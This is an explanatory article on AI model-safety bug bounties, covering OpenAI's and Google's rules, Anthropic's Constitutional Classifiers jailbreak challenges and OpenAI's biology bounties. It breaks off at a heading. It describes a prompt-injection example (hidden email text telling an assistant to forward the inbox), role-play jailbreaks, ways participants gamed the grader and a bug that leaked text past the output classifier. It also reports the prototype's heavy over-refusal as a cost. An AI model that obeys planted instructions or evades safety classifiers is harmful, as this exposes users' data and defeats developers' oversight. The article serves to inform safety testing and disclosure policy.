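# Model-safety bug bounties at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

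## Bug bounties, jailbreaks and the companies' rules in 2023

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products, under rules it publishes or agrees with participants. Software companies used bounties well before chatbots became popular. Google, which calls its bounties vulnerability reward programs (VRPs), paid out $6.5 million in 2019, including a single reward of $201,337, according to Engadget. Since 2023 the developers of large AI models have also run bounties, and they have had to decide whether a dangerous answer from a chatbot counts as a flaw worth paying for.

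Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run three kinds of bounty between them. A security bounty pays for conventional flaws in a company's software, accounts and infrastructure. An agent-abuse bounty pays for ways an outsider can turn an AI product against its users or its maker. A jailbreak bounty pays for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. Anthropic announced a jailbreak bounty in August 2024 and OpenAI began one in July 2025. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI and Google already had rules on AI flaws in 2023, so whether either later followed Anthropic depends partly on what those rules already covered.

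### How a bounty works

Suppose a website lets members write a short profile, and a researcher discovers that the profile field also accepts program code. The site stores the code, and the browser of anyone who opens the profile runs it. Security specialists call this stored cross-site scripting, or stored XSS. The researcher might test it with harmless code that displays a greeting, but an attacker's code could steal the visitor's login.

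Before testing, the researcher reads the scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the program will pay for. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host bounties for other companies, have their customers write the scope in advance. Bugcrowd calls this document an engagement brief. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a customer's policy also sets confidentiality terms and can override the platform's general rules. If the profile page is in scope, the researcher files a report, initially confidential, with numbered steps, the affected address, a working demonstration and an account of what an attacker could do.

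An analyst then tries to reproduce the flaw by following the steps and checking whether the greeting pops up. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* allows roughly two to four business days for this check, and another four to ten days for the company's team to confirm the impact.

Severity largely determines the size of a bounty. Bugcrowd (2017) published a scale from Priority 1 to Priority 5 with a recommended rating for each common type of flaw. The rating is a baseline, and the company that owns the program makes the final decision. Google uses a grid of likelihood and impact. Under the March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover product features that people can misuse, a likely attack with a high impact can earn up to $13,337, while an unlikely attack with a low impact earns only a mention in the hall of fame.

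HackerOne's timetable puts payment about two weeks after submission, although programs differ and some wait for the fix. The flaw has to be reproducible and new to the company, so a second researcher who reports the same flaw a day later normally gets nothing. The company fixes the flaw by changing the site's code, and anyone can then see that the original steps no longer work.

Disclosure is the last stage, and the company controls most of it. HackerOne offers its customers three disclosure settings. By default, a report on a resolved flaw becomes public within 30 days of a request unless somebody objects. Under the "mutual agreement" setting, the company must approve publication, but a researcher who has asked repeatedly and heard nothing for 180 days may publish if the program's policy does not forbid it. The strictest setting allows no disclosure. Private programs, which admit only invited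 or accepted participants, prohibit disclosure by default, and HackerOne advises researchers who want to publish in any form not to join them.

The platform takes in submissions, triages them, handles payment and offers mediation when a researcher and a company disagree. Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023) defines triage as "the validation and prioritization of findings between hackers and program owners". Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's staff respond first and validate each report with the researcher, and GitLab usually trusts the result without repeating the test.

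Researchers also need some assurance that nobody will sue or prosecute them for the testing. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. JD Supra pointed out that this did not affect civil suits, so a company could still sue a researcher. Much of that risk is removed by a safe harbor, which is a company's statement that it authorizes good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. In HackerOne's view, a good safe harbor applies by default, cannot lapse retroactively, and does not let the company alone decide what counted as good faith, but it also does not protect extortion.

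HackerOne introduced its standard safe harbor in 2022 for websites, software and infrastructure. In January 2026 it added a separate one for AI research that covers attempts to get past a model's safety measures, saying that legal ambiguity was slowing the testing of AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). Researchers who tried to jailbreak chatbots in 2023 had no standard safe harbor that covered this work.

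### Software flaws, prompt injections and jailbreaks

The profile field has an ordinary software flaw. The site's designers intended it to hold text, but it runs code, which harms other visitors.

A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where someone else's AI system will read it. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize the day's email, which includes a stranger's message with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to end the summary with a joke about penguins. The assistant adds the joke because the model does not reliably separate the material it is reading from the instructions it should follow. This can happen even when the mail software works correctly and the user does nothing unusual. An attacker could use the same weakness to steal the user's email by planting an instruction to forward the inbox.

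A user can jailbreak a chatbot without involving anyone else. For example, a chatbot may refuse a direct request to swear but comply when the user asks for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate. OpenAI has used rude language as an example of a jailbreak too trivial to reward. In this case, the user is both the attacker and the recipient of the output, and nobody's account or data has changed. Any harm falls on people outside the conversation, and only when the output is worse than swearing, such as help with a weapon.

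That difference affects what companies will pay for, because a vulnerability is usually defined as a flaw that an intruder can exploit. HackerOne describes one as a software bug that lets an attacker violate a security policy. OpenAI applies a similar test when it assigns CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalog of known software flaws. A flaw qualifies if it could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. Jailbreaks do not qualify, and OpenAI directs people who find them to other channels.

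### Why jailbreaks fit the bounty model badly

A programmer can fix the profile field by finding and rewriting the faulty lines of code, but the pirate request doesn't depend on a faulty line. The model wrote the scene with the same general ability it uses to write other dialogue, so its maker can only retrain it or put a filter around it. The usual filter is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that monitors a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous exchanges. A stricter classifier stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic described this trade-off in July 2026 for the cybersecurity classifiers on one of its models. It had deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

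Variants are a second difficulty. If the maker blocks the pirate prompt, a user can try a sailor, a drill sergeant or a translation into Portuguese. A bounty pays the first person to report a flaw, so somebody has to decide whether the sailor prompt is a new flaw or a variation of the old one, and there is no obvious rule for deciding. Reproducing a flaw is also less certain, because chatbots add some randomness to each answer and a prompt that works on one attempt can fail on the next.

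*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, so both have first-hand experience of the reporting channels they criticize and a professional interest in better ones.

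Google has defended its exclusion of jailbreaks by saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not accept that jailbreaks are too hard to fix, and answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of them from a few examples. These claims can both be true, since a developer may be able to block one class quickly and still face many others. A report would then be valuable to the company, but the company could not tell the researcher, as it could with the profile field, that the problem had gone away.

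Severity is the hardest part to settle. Stored XSS on a given page does much the same damage whoever exploits it, and Bugcrowd has long published a severity rating for it. Bugcrowd (2023) first added language-model flaws to its ratings on December 19, 2023, after OpenAI and Google had both written their rules for that year. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and it offered a draft that covered only cybersecurity.

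Anthropic's severity rating for a jailbreak depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere, so it can change even if the model doesn't. One of Anthropic's worked examples uses Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak producing the same output today would rate zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

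The developer also usually grades the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to mark reports down, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Those who run ordinary bug bounties also make the final decision and presumably face a similar temptation, but a researcher reporting a stored XSS bug can at least point to a published baseline.

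### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI was the first of the three companies to face these difficulties, and it responded by limiting what its bounty covered. On April 11, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a bounty on Bugcrowd, open to anyone, with rewards from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". The scope included ChatGPT, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's corporate accounts with outside suppliers.

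A day later, Fortune (2023) had already counted 14 accepted flaws, with an average payment of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but a single payment of $6,500 raised the average.

OpenAI's original rules on Bugcrowd excluded jailbreaks. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope". OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that addressing them often takes substantial research. It asked people to report these issues through a separate form so its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. At the time, researchers had recently found jailbreaks that got ChatGPT to write malicious code.

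OpenAI made one exception to the exclusion, for problems with a model's responses that had "an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. A prompt that got ChatGPT to expose another customer's data might therefore earn a reward, but one that only got it to explain something forbidden would not. OpenAI still excluded jailbreaks from a separate bounty in 2026, and reserved case-by-case rewards for other flaws with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

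OpenAI also barred participants from publishing what they submitted, even though the bounty was public rather than invitation-only. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told TechTarget that the rule was "shortsighted" and served neither the public nor OpenAI. She argued that the best researchers refuse to give up their right to speak for a payment that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about any flaw the company chooses not to fix. OpenAI declined to comment.

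### The White House commitments

Three months later, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised the US government that they would encourage outsiders to report flaws. The White House's July 21 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also lists Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft as signatories. The seven companies agreed to help with "third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities in their AI systems", since some problems persist after release and a good reporting mechanism lets companies find and fix them quickly. On September 12, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability accepted the same wording (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

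*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's fuller text of the July commitments, mentions bounties, which the fact sheets do not. In the fourth commitment, the companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or "to include AI systems in ...".

The word "or" let a company keep its promise without paying for jailbreaks. By taking the second route, it could add its chatbot to the products covered by its security bounty and go on refusing jailbreaks. OpenAI's April program already looked much like this. A company that took the first route could well end up paying for jailbreaks, since "unsafe behaviors" naturally describes what they bring out. The text does mention "attempts to circumvent safeguards", but in a different commitment, on sharing information among companies and governments.

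The promise was also narrow. Where the commitments concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of the existing frontier. A company could therefore leave its existing chatbots out of any bounty without breaking its word. The promise also had no enforcement mechanism. An Associated Press story carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not detail who would hold the companies accountable. Still, by mid-2023 every large American developer had accepted a document that included the idea of paying outsiders for reports of unsafe model behavior, which makes it harder to treat a later jailbreak bounty at any one of them as an idea borrowed from a rival.

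### Google's criteria

In October 2023 Google published criteria for reports about its AI products. The criteria were far more detailed than OpenAI's rules and sorted flaws by type of attack.

| Type of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose responses feed decisions that directly affect users; extraction of a product's initial prompt, if it contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, false statements and other bad content in the tester's own session |
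| Training data extraction | Recovery of sensitive, non-public items from the training data | Recovery of public or nonsensitive items |
| Manipulating models | Hidden triggers ("backdoors") and tampering with training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, in a way an attacker can abuse | Wrong outputs with no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm |
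| Model theft | Extraction of the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact extraction, or extraction from a model that is not confidential |
| Other flaws | Anything that clearly meets Google's general standard for a security or abuse issue | Harm already possible with other tools; problems Google knows about; possible copyright issues |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them exactly has copied the model. Training data extraction recovers some of the data a model memorized during training, which matters if that data includes someone's private records. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a model to give a wrong answer. A spam sender might use one to get past an AI filter.

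Nearly everything in the middle column either harms someone other than the tester or exposes a secret belonging to Google. The inbox-stealing version of the penguin joke from the stranger's email fits the first row well. The pirate scene has neither a victim nor a secret, and Google listed jailbreaks "in your own session" as out of scope, with no exception for especially dangerous answers. Under the criteria as written, a prompt that drew out instructions for a chemical weapon would have earned no more than one that drew out swearing. Google directed reports of content problems to a separate channel.

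Google also refused to pay for harmful answers that were already available online. Anthropic used the same reasoning almost three years later in its Log4Shell example. That test alone would have allowed a reward for a jailbreak that produced something new and dangerous, but the own-session rule excluded such jailbreaks too.

The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks cannot fully explain their exclusion, because Google pays for reports of other problems that have no neat fix. Its abuse program, whose rules later carried the same AI criteria, distinguishes security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature and call for protections around it. One of its examples is a technique for distorting a business's rating on Google Maps with many fake reviews that Google's systems miss. The technique can earn a reward even though Google will not stop offering reviews on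 Maps and spammers will try variants. A jailbreak is similar in several respects, but it does not harm a Google user or Google's platform, and that seems to have mattered at least as much as the difficulty of fixing it.

Google offered money for the flaws in scope. Its criteria list problems it already knows about as "not eligible for reward", which implies that new ones can be, and the abuse program's rules base the amount on the attack's impact and probability and on the kind of target. Google therefore had a bounty for prompt injection, data extraction and model theft about ten months before Anthropic announced its invitation-only jailbreak bounty in August 2024. Anthropic offered to pay for what testers could get a model to write in their own sessions, which OpenAI and Google had both declined to do.

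## Anthropic's invitation-only jailbreak bounty, 2024 and 2025

On August 8, 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* named two high-risk areas, cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials). HackerOne would host the program, and only invited researchers could take part. Applications closed on August 16, and Anthropic planned to contact successful applicants in the fall. It wanted to start with a small group so that it could answer submissions quickly, and planned to open the program more widely later.

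These terms avoided some of the problems that had led OpenAI to leave jailbreaks out of its bounty. Anthropic would count a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions, so a prompt that produced one profane role-play scene would earn nothing. The number of questions answered also gave Anthropic a rough measure of severity. The safeguard was still in development, so Anthropic could retrain it on participants' findings before any customer depended on it.

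### An earlier private program

In announcing the new program, Anthropic said it had already been running an invitation-only bounty on HackerOne that paid for "model safety issues" in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, which had the news first, was therefore wrong about Anthropic when it said that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. The same article described the new program as an expansion of an invitation-only one, as did HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

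Axios was more accurate about the other companies. OpenAI's and Google's published rules both excluded jailbreaks at the time, and Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many developers' bounties excluded them. Anthropic's earlier program covered any "model safety issue", which may or may not have included jailbreaks. Anthropic was therefore the first of the three companies to announce a bounty for universal jailbreaks, but it had already started paying for model safety reports in a private program.

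Anthropic kept this work separate from conventional security. In November 2024, it listed two private bounties on HackerOne, one for model safety and one for security vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2024). The rules of its security bounty exclude jailbreaks, much as OpenAI's do, and give an email address for reporting them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The unreleased safeguard was a prototype of what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one safety classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. Both are language models that Anthropic retrained solely for this task.

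The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. For every category on the list, Anthropic generates large numbers of prompts and answers using a model that has not been trained to refuse. It then creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on the results, along with harmless text. If a new danger comes up, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

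In one experiment, including the allowed categories improved the classifiers' performance against jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to tell harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry more precisely. Anthropic could then make the classifiers stricter without having them refuse ordinary requests more often.

The input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. As the model writes, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. A single estimate above a threshold permanently stops the answer. To account for this, Anthropic has the classifier learn at first from its estimate at each token, then gradually shifts the training to the highest estimate so far.

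### The ten-question test

Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with the prototype in place. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. The questions all concerned CBRN, so the test did not cover cybersecurity, the other area in the announcement.

To decide what counted as detailed, Anthropic asked a version of the model without safeguards the questions and turned its answers into checklists of key information. A grading model compared each participant's answers with the checklists. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safeguards, and the payment rose with the number of questions passed. For most of the program, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

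About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, after using its Claude 3 Opus model to score most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of those invited as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The researchers used usage logs and a participant survey to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The "more than 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually cites reflects the low end of that range, although participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

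Over two months, nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants filed 113 reports, of which Anthropic set aside 28 as inapplicable, off-topic or replaced by a later version. Nine reports passed on more than six questions when answers needed half the detail of an unguarded answer. When Anthropic required similar detail instead, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant reached six only by combining several reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including rewards for partial successes and just under $3,000 for people who answered the survey.

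One reported jailbreak seemed to get answers to every question. Anthropic traced this to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm, so it did not count the report. That was fair as a judgment of the classifiers, but an attacker could still have used the leaked text.

The half-detail mark overstated the success of some jailbreaks and may have understated that of others. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants had asked for something vaguer than the forbidden question and received long, general answers that happened to match the checklist, so some passing answers would have been of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Participants were also paid as soon as they reached half the detail, and some might have gone further if they had had a reason to. The questions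 varied widely in difficulty, with only four reports passing on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

Anthropic also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards to see how much each safeguard contributed. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safeguards. The rate was that low because participants had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers. Ordinary refusal training lowered it only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier too reduced it to 0.5%.

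Anthropic cares about universal jailbreaks because a weapon takes many steps to make, and a novice can't check the model's advice at each one. To illustrate this, Sharma and colleagues assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% with half the detail. They also assumed that an attacker gets a full answer for 60% of the steps, the best participant's score, and half the detail for the rest. Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance of completing the process was about 100,000 times smaller than with an unguarded model. Most of that difference comes from treating the steps as independent and a single failure as final. As the researchers acknowledge, a real attacker could notice that a step had failed and ask again, so the conclusion that partial answers are less useful is more reliable than the estimate of how much less.

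### The cost of the prototype

The prototype would have been unusable as a product. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless. A system that strict will block many jailbreaks just by refusing so much. The prototype also needed a lot of computing power, because both classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded.

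Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with more training data and a longer list of harmless topics. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

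The fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38% of traffic overstates the improvement, because the new version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider set of topics from the bounty, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a very large improvement. It also did well on the participants' old prompts, but they had written those to beat a different set of classifiers. People who worked with chemistry would have been wrongly refused more often than the average user, because the chemical-weapons version wrongly flagged about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems.

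### What zero successes among 183 people can show

If every active participant had the same chance, *p*, of finding a universal jailbreak, independent of the others' results, the chance that all 183 would fail would be (1 − *p*)^183. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/183), or about 1.6%. The rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after zero successes in *n* trials, gives the same figure. With 95% confidence, then, no more than about 1.6% of comparable people would succeed in the same test.

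Even if this limit is correct, it is not very reassuring. If 1,000 such people had tried, as many as 16 could have succeeded, and if just one of them published the method, others could use it.

The assumptions behind the limit are also doubtful. Participants clearly did not have equal chances, since the 183 included both full-time bug hunters and newcomers, and 15 prompts were enough to qualify as active. If only 20 of them had a realistic chance of success, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 14% for people of their ability. Their results were probably not independent either. Many probably started from the same published jailbreaks, and a classifier that blocks one of these stops everyone who relies on it, so 183 failures are weaker evidence than 183 independent attempts would be.

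It is also unclear how closely the participants resembled real attackers. Anthropic had screened them for ethics, and anyone who intended to misuse a universal jailbreak, or could sell one for more than $15,000, had no reason to report it. For both reasons, the true success rate among attackers could be higher than the limit. It could also be lower, because Anthropic described the system's design to participants and told them which answers had passed, help that a real attacker would not have.

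Finally, the limit applies to one prototype over two months. It is not direct evidence about the cheaper classifiers that Anthropic could afford to run, which it opened to the public next.

### The open demo of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. On February 5 Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

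Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Its chart of the results also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out visitors who never got that far. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two:

| Team | Result |
|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, the first to do so |
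| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all eight levels, but with several separate jailbreaks |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Passed all eight levels with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal |
| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels with several separate jailbreaks |

Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer supplied in advance for the last one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that the other two teams, which had no universal jailbreak, used several individual ones. Anthropic had promised $30,000 but paid $55,000 because it decided to reward all four teams.

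Participants broke the demo but not the prototype, although the average participant spent less time on the demo (about 11 hours, compared with about 26). The demo's guard was probably much less strict. The demo dealt with chemical weapons, as the cheaper version did, and Anthropic presented it as a test before using the method in its products, which it could hardly have done with a system that refused 44% of requests. The task was also narrower, and eight questions on a single subject should be easier to answer with one method than ten questions spread across CBRN.

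Participants also got much more feedback than in the earlier test, where they could usually revise a report once. The demo's grader let them check one answer after another. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses they found. The grader made some mistakes, mostly by refusing to grade, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

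Because so many conditions changed at once, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the guard. The demo result is consistent with the 1.6% limit, since at that rate five or six of 339 people would have found a universal jailbreak, and only one team did. The practical conclusion did change, because Anthropic now knew that outsiders could completely break a version of the classifiers within a week.

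### The rounds of May 2025

For its next round, Anthropic went back to invitations and raised the top reward to $25,000. It gave participants access until May 18 to an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The program started with researchers from the 2024 round and accepted applications from others. It no longer covered cybersecurity, only CBRN.

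On May 22 the participants moved to a new program on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was releasing the model with the stricter protections that its safety framework requires for models that might substantially help novices with CBRN weapons. The new program had no announced end date. It was still invitation-only, but participants were now attacking classifiers in everyday use.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also said that the new measures were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep the model from giving out single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. A participant could therefore get Opus 4 to say something alarming about chemistry without defeating the safeguards the bounty was meant to test.

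Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums, provided that they elicited information about biological threats. Its safety report lists both new and publicly available jailbreaks among the bounty's targets, although the announcement did not specify a reward for the public ones. Ordinary bounties pay the person who discovers a flaw. Accepting reports from other people makes sense for jailbreaks, because a method already circulating on a forum is more dangerous than one that only its inventor knows, and the inventor may not want to deal with Anthropic.

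According to the same report, when Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it uses a language model to generate many variations on it and trains a classifier to block them. It aims to finish within days or weeks, depending on the threat. In Anthropic's research, this method worked well against attacks that resembled the original and less well against others. By May 2025, the bounty and other testing had uncovered "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company said it had found effective remedies for them.

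### Results for later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives bounty results for four versions of the classifiers. The oldest version guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results probably come from the round that ended in May 2025. Participants in that round faced eight CBRN questions, and four of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one, about as long as the average active participant had spent on the 2024 prototype.

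The original design used separate classifiers to check the prompt and the answer, so an attacker could get the model to write an answer that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. This was safer but took 50% more compute, so Anthropic reduced the compute in two steps. It first added a small classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. It then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes.

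The table compares the four versions. A serious jailbreak is one that answered more than five of the eight questions at the half-detail mark.

| Version | Model it guarded | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Answered all eight | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
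| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are large and plausible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the version of early 2025. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version in the first row of the table, and the two versions in between refused slightly less often than the newest one.

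Serious jailbreaks fell steadily in the table, but the counts are so small that the fall is weaker evidence of improved safety than it appears. If the oldest and newest versions were equally easy to break, and every attempt had the same chance of success, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding one serious jailbreak or none in the newest. Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the payments for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. Participants may therefore have reported fewer partial successes, which would lower the count of serious jailbreaks even if the classifiers had not improved.

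The two-stage version also shows that a system can pass the bounty and still have universal jailbreaks. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against it without getting answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of work. By January 2026, testers had spent about 1,700 hours on the newest version without finding a universal jailbreak, less than half the estimated effort spent on the 2024 prototype.

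## OpenAI's biology jailbreak bounties, 2025 and 2026

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single prompt to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent was a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) restricted entry to invited researchers and successful applicants.

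In 2023 OpenAI had refused to pay for jailbreaks because they were not discrete bugs it could directly fix. The new bounty partly avoided that problem, because OpenAI chose the questions in advance and a prompt either cleared all of them or did not. Anthropic had also used ten questions in 2024 and had set its own top reward at $25,000 in May 2025. OpenAI had probably looked at Anthropic's earlier program, although it did not mention Anthropic in its announcement and ten is an obvious number to choose.

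### Four rounds

OpenAI has announced four rounds, the last of which has no end date.

| Product tested | Questions | Top reward | Other rewards | Applications | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts; smaller sums for partial success | July 17 to 29, 2025 | From July 29, 2025 |
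| GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | The same | August 25 to September 15, 2025 | From September 16, 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, on biology | $25,000, then $50,000 from July 9, 2026 | Smaller sums for partial success | April 23 to June 22, 2026 | Until July 27, 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 | Smaller sums for partial success | Open since July 9, 2026 | No end date |

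The entry rules hardly changed during 2025. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They also needed a ChatGPT account and a signed non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI also invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Applications for the second round opened on August 25, according to its application page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). The announcement, *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), is dated September 5, so anyone who learned of the round that day had ten days to apply.

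By the third round, in April 2026, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited the test to Codex Desktop, the desktop application for the company's coding agent. OpenAI also halved the number of questions, removed chemistry and dropped the $10,000 reward for using several prompts. Applicants who missed the first group could still join a later one.

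On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a standing private program, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 for the remaining 18 days of that model's testing. Applicants to the GPT-5.5 round did not have to reapply, and new applicants no longer had to write a plan.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly announced a round since then, although it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Participants may be testing both, because OpenAI described the program as covering its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward. OpenAI also promised to tell its researchers about any change in scope, which it could do privately.

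### The pass rule

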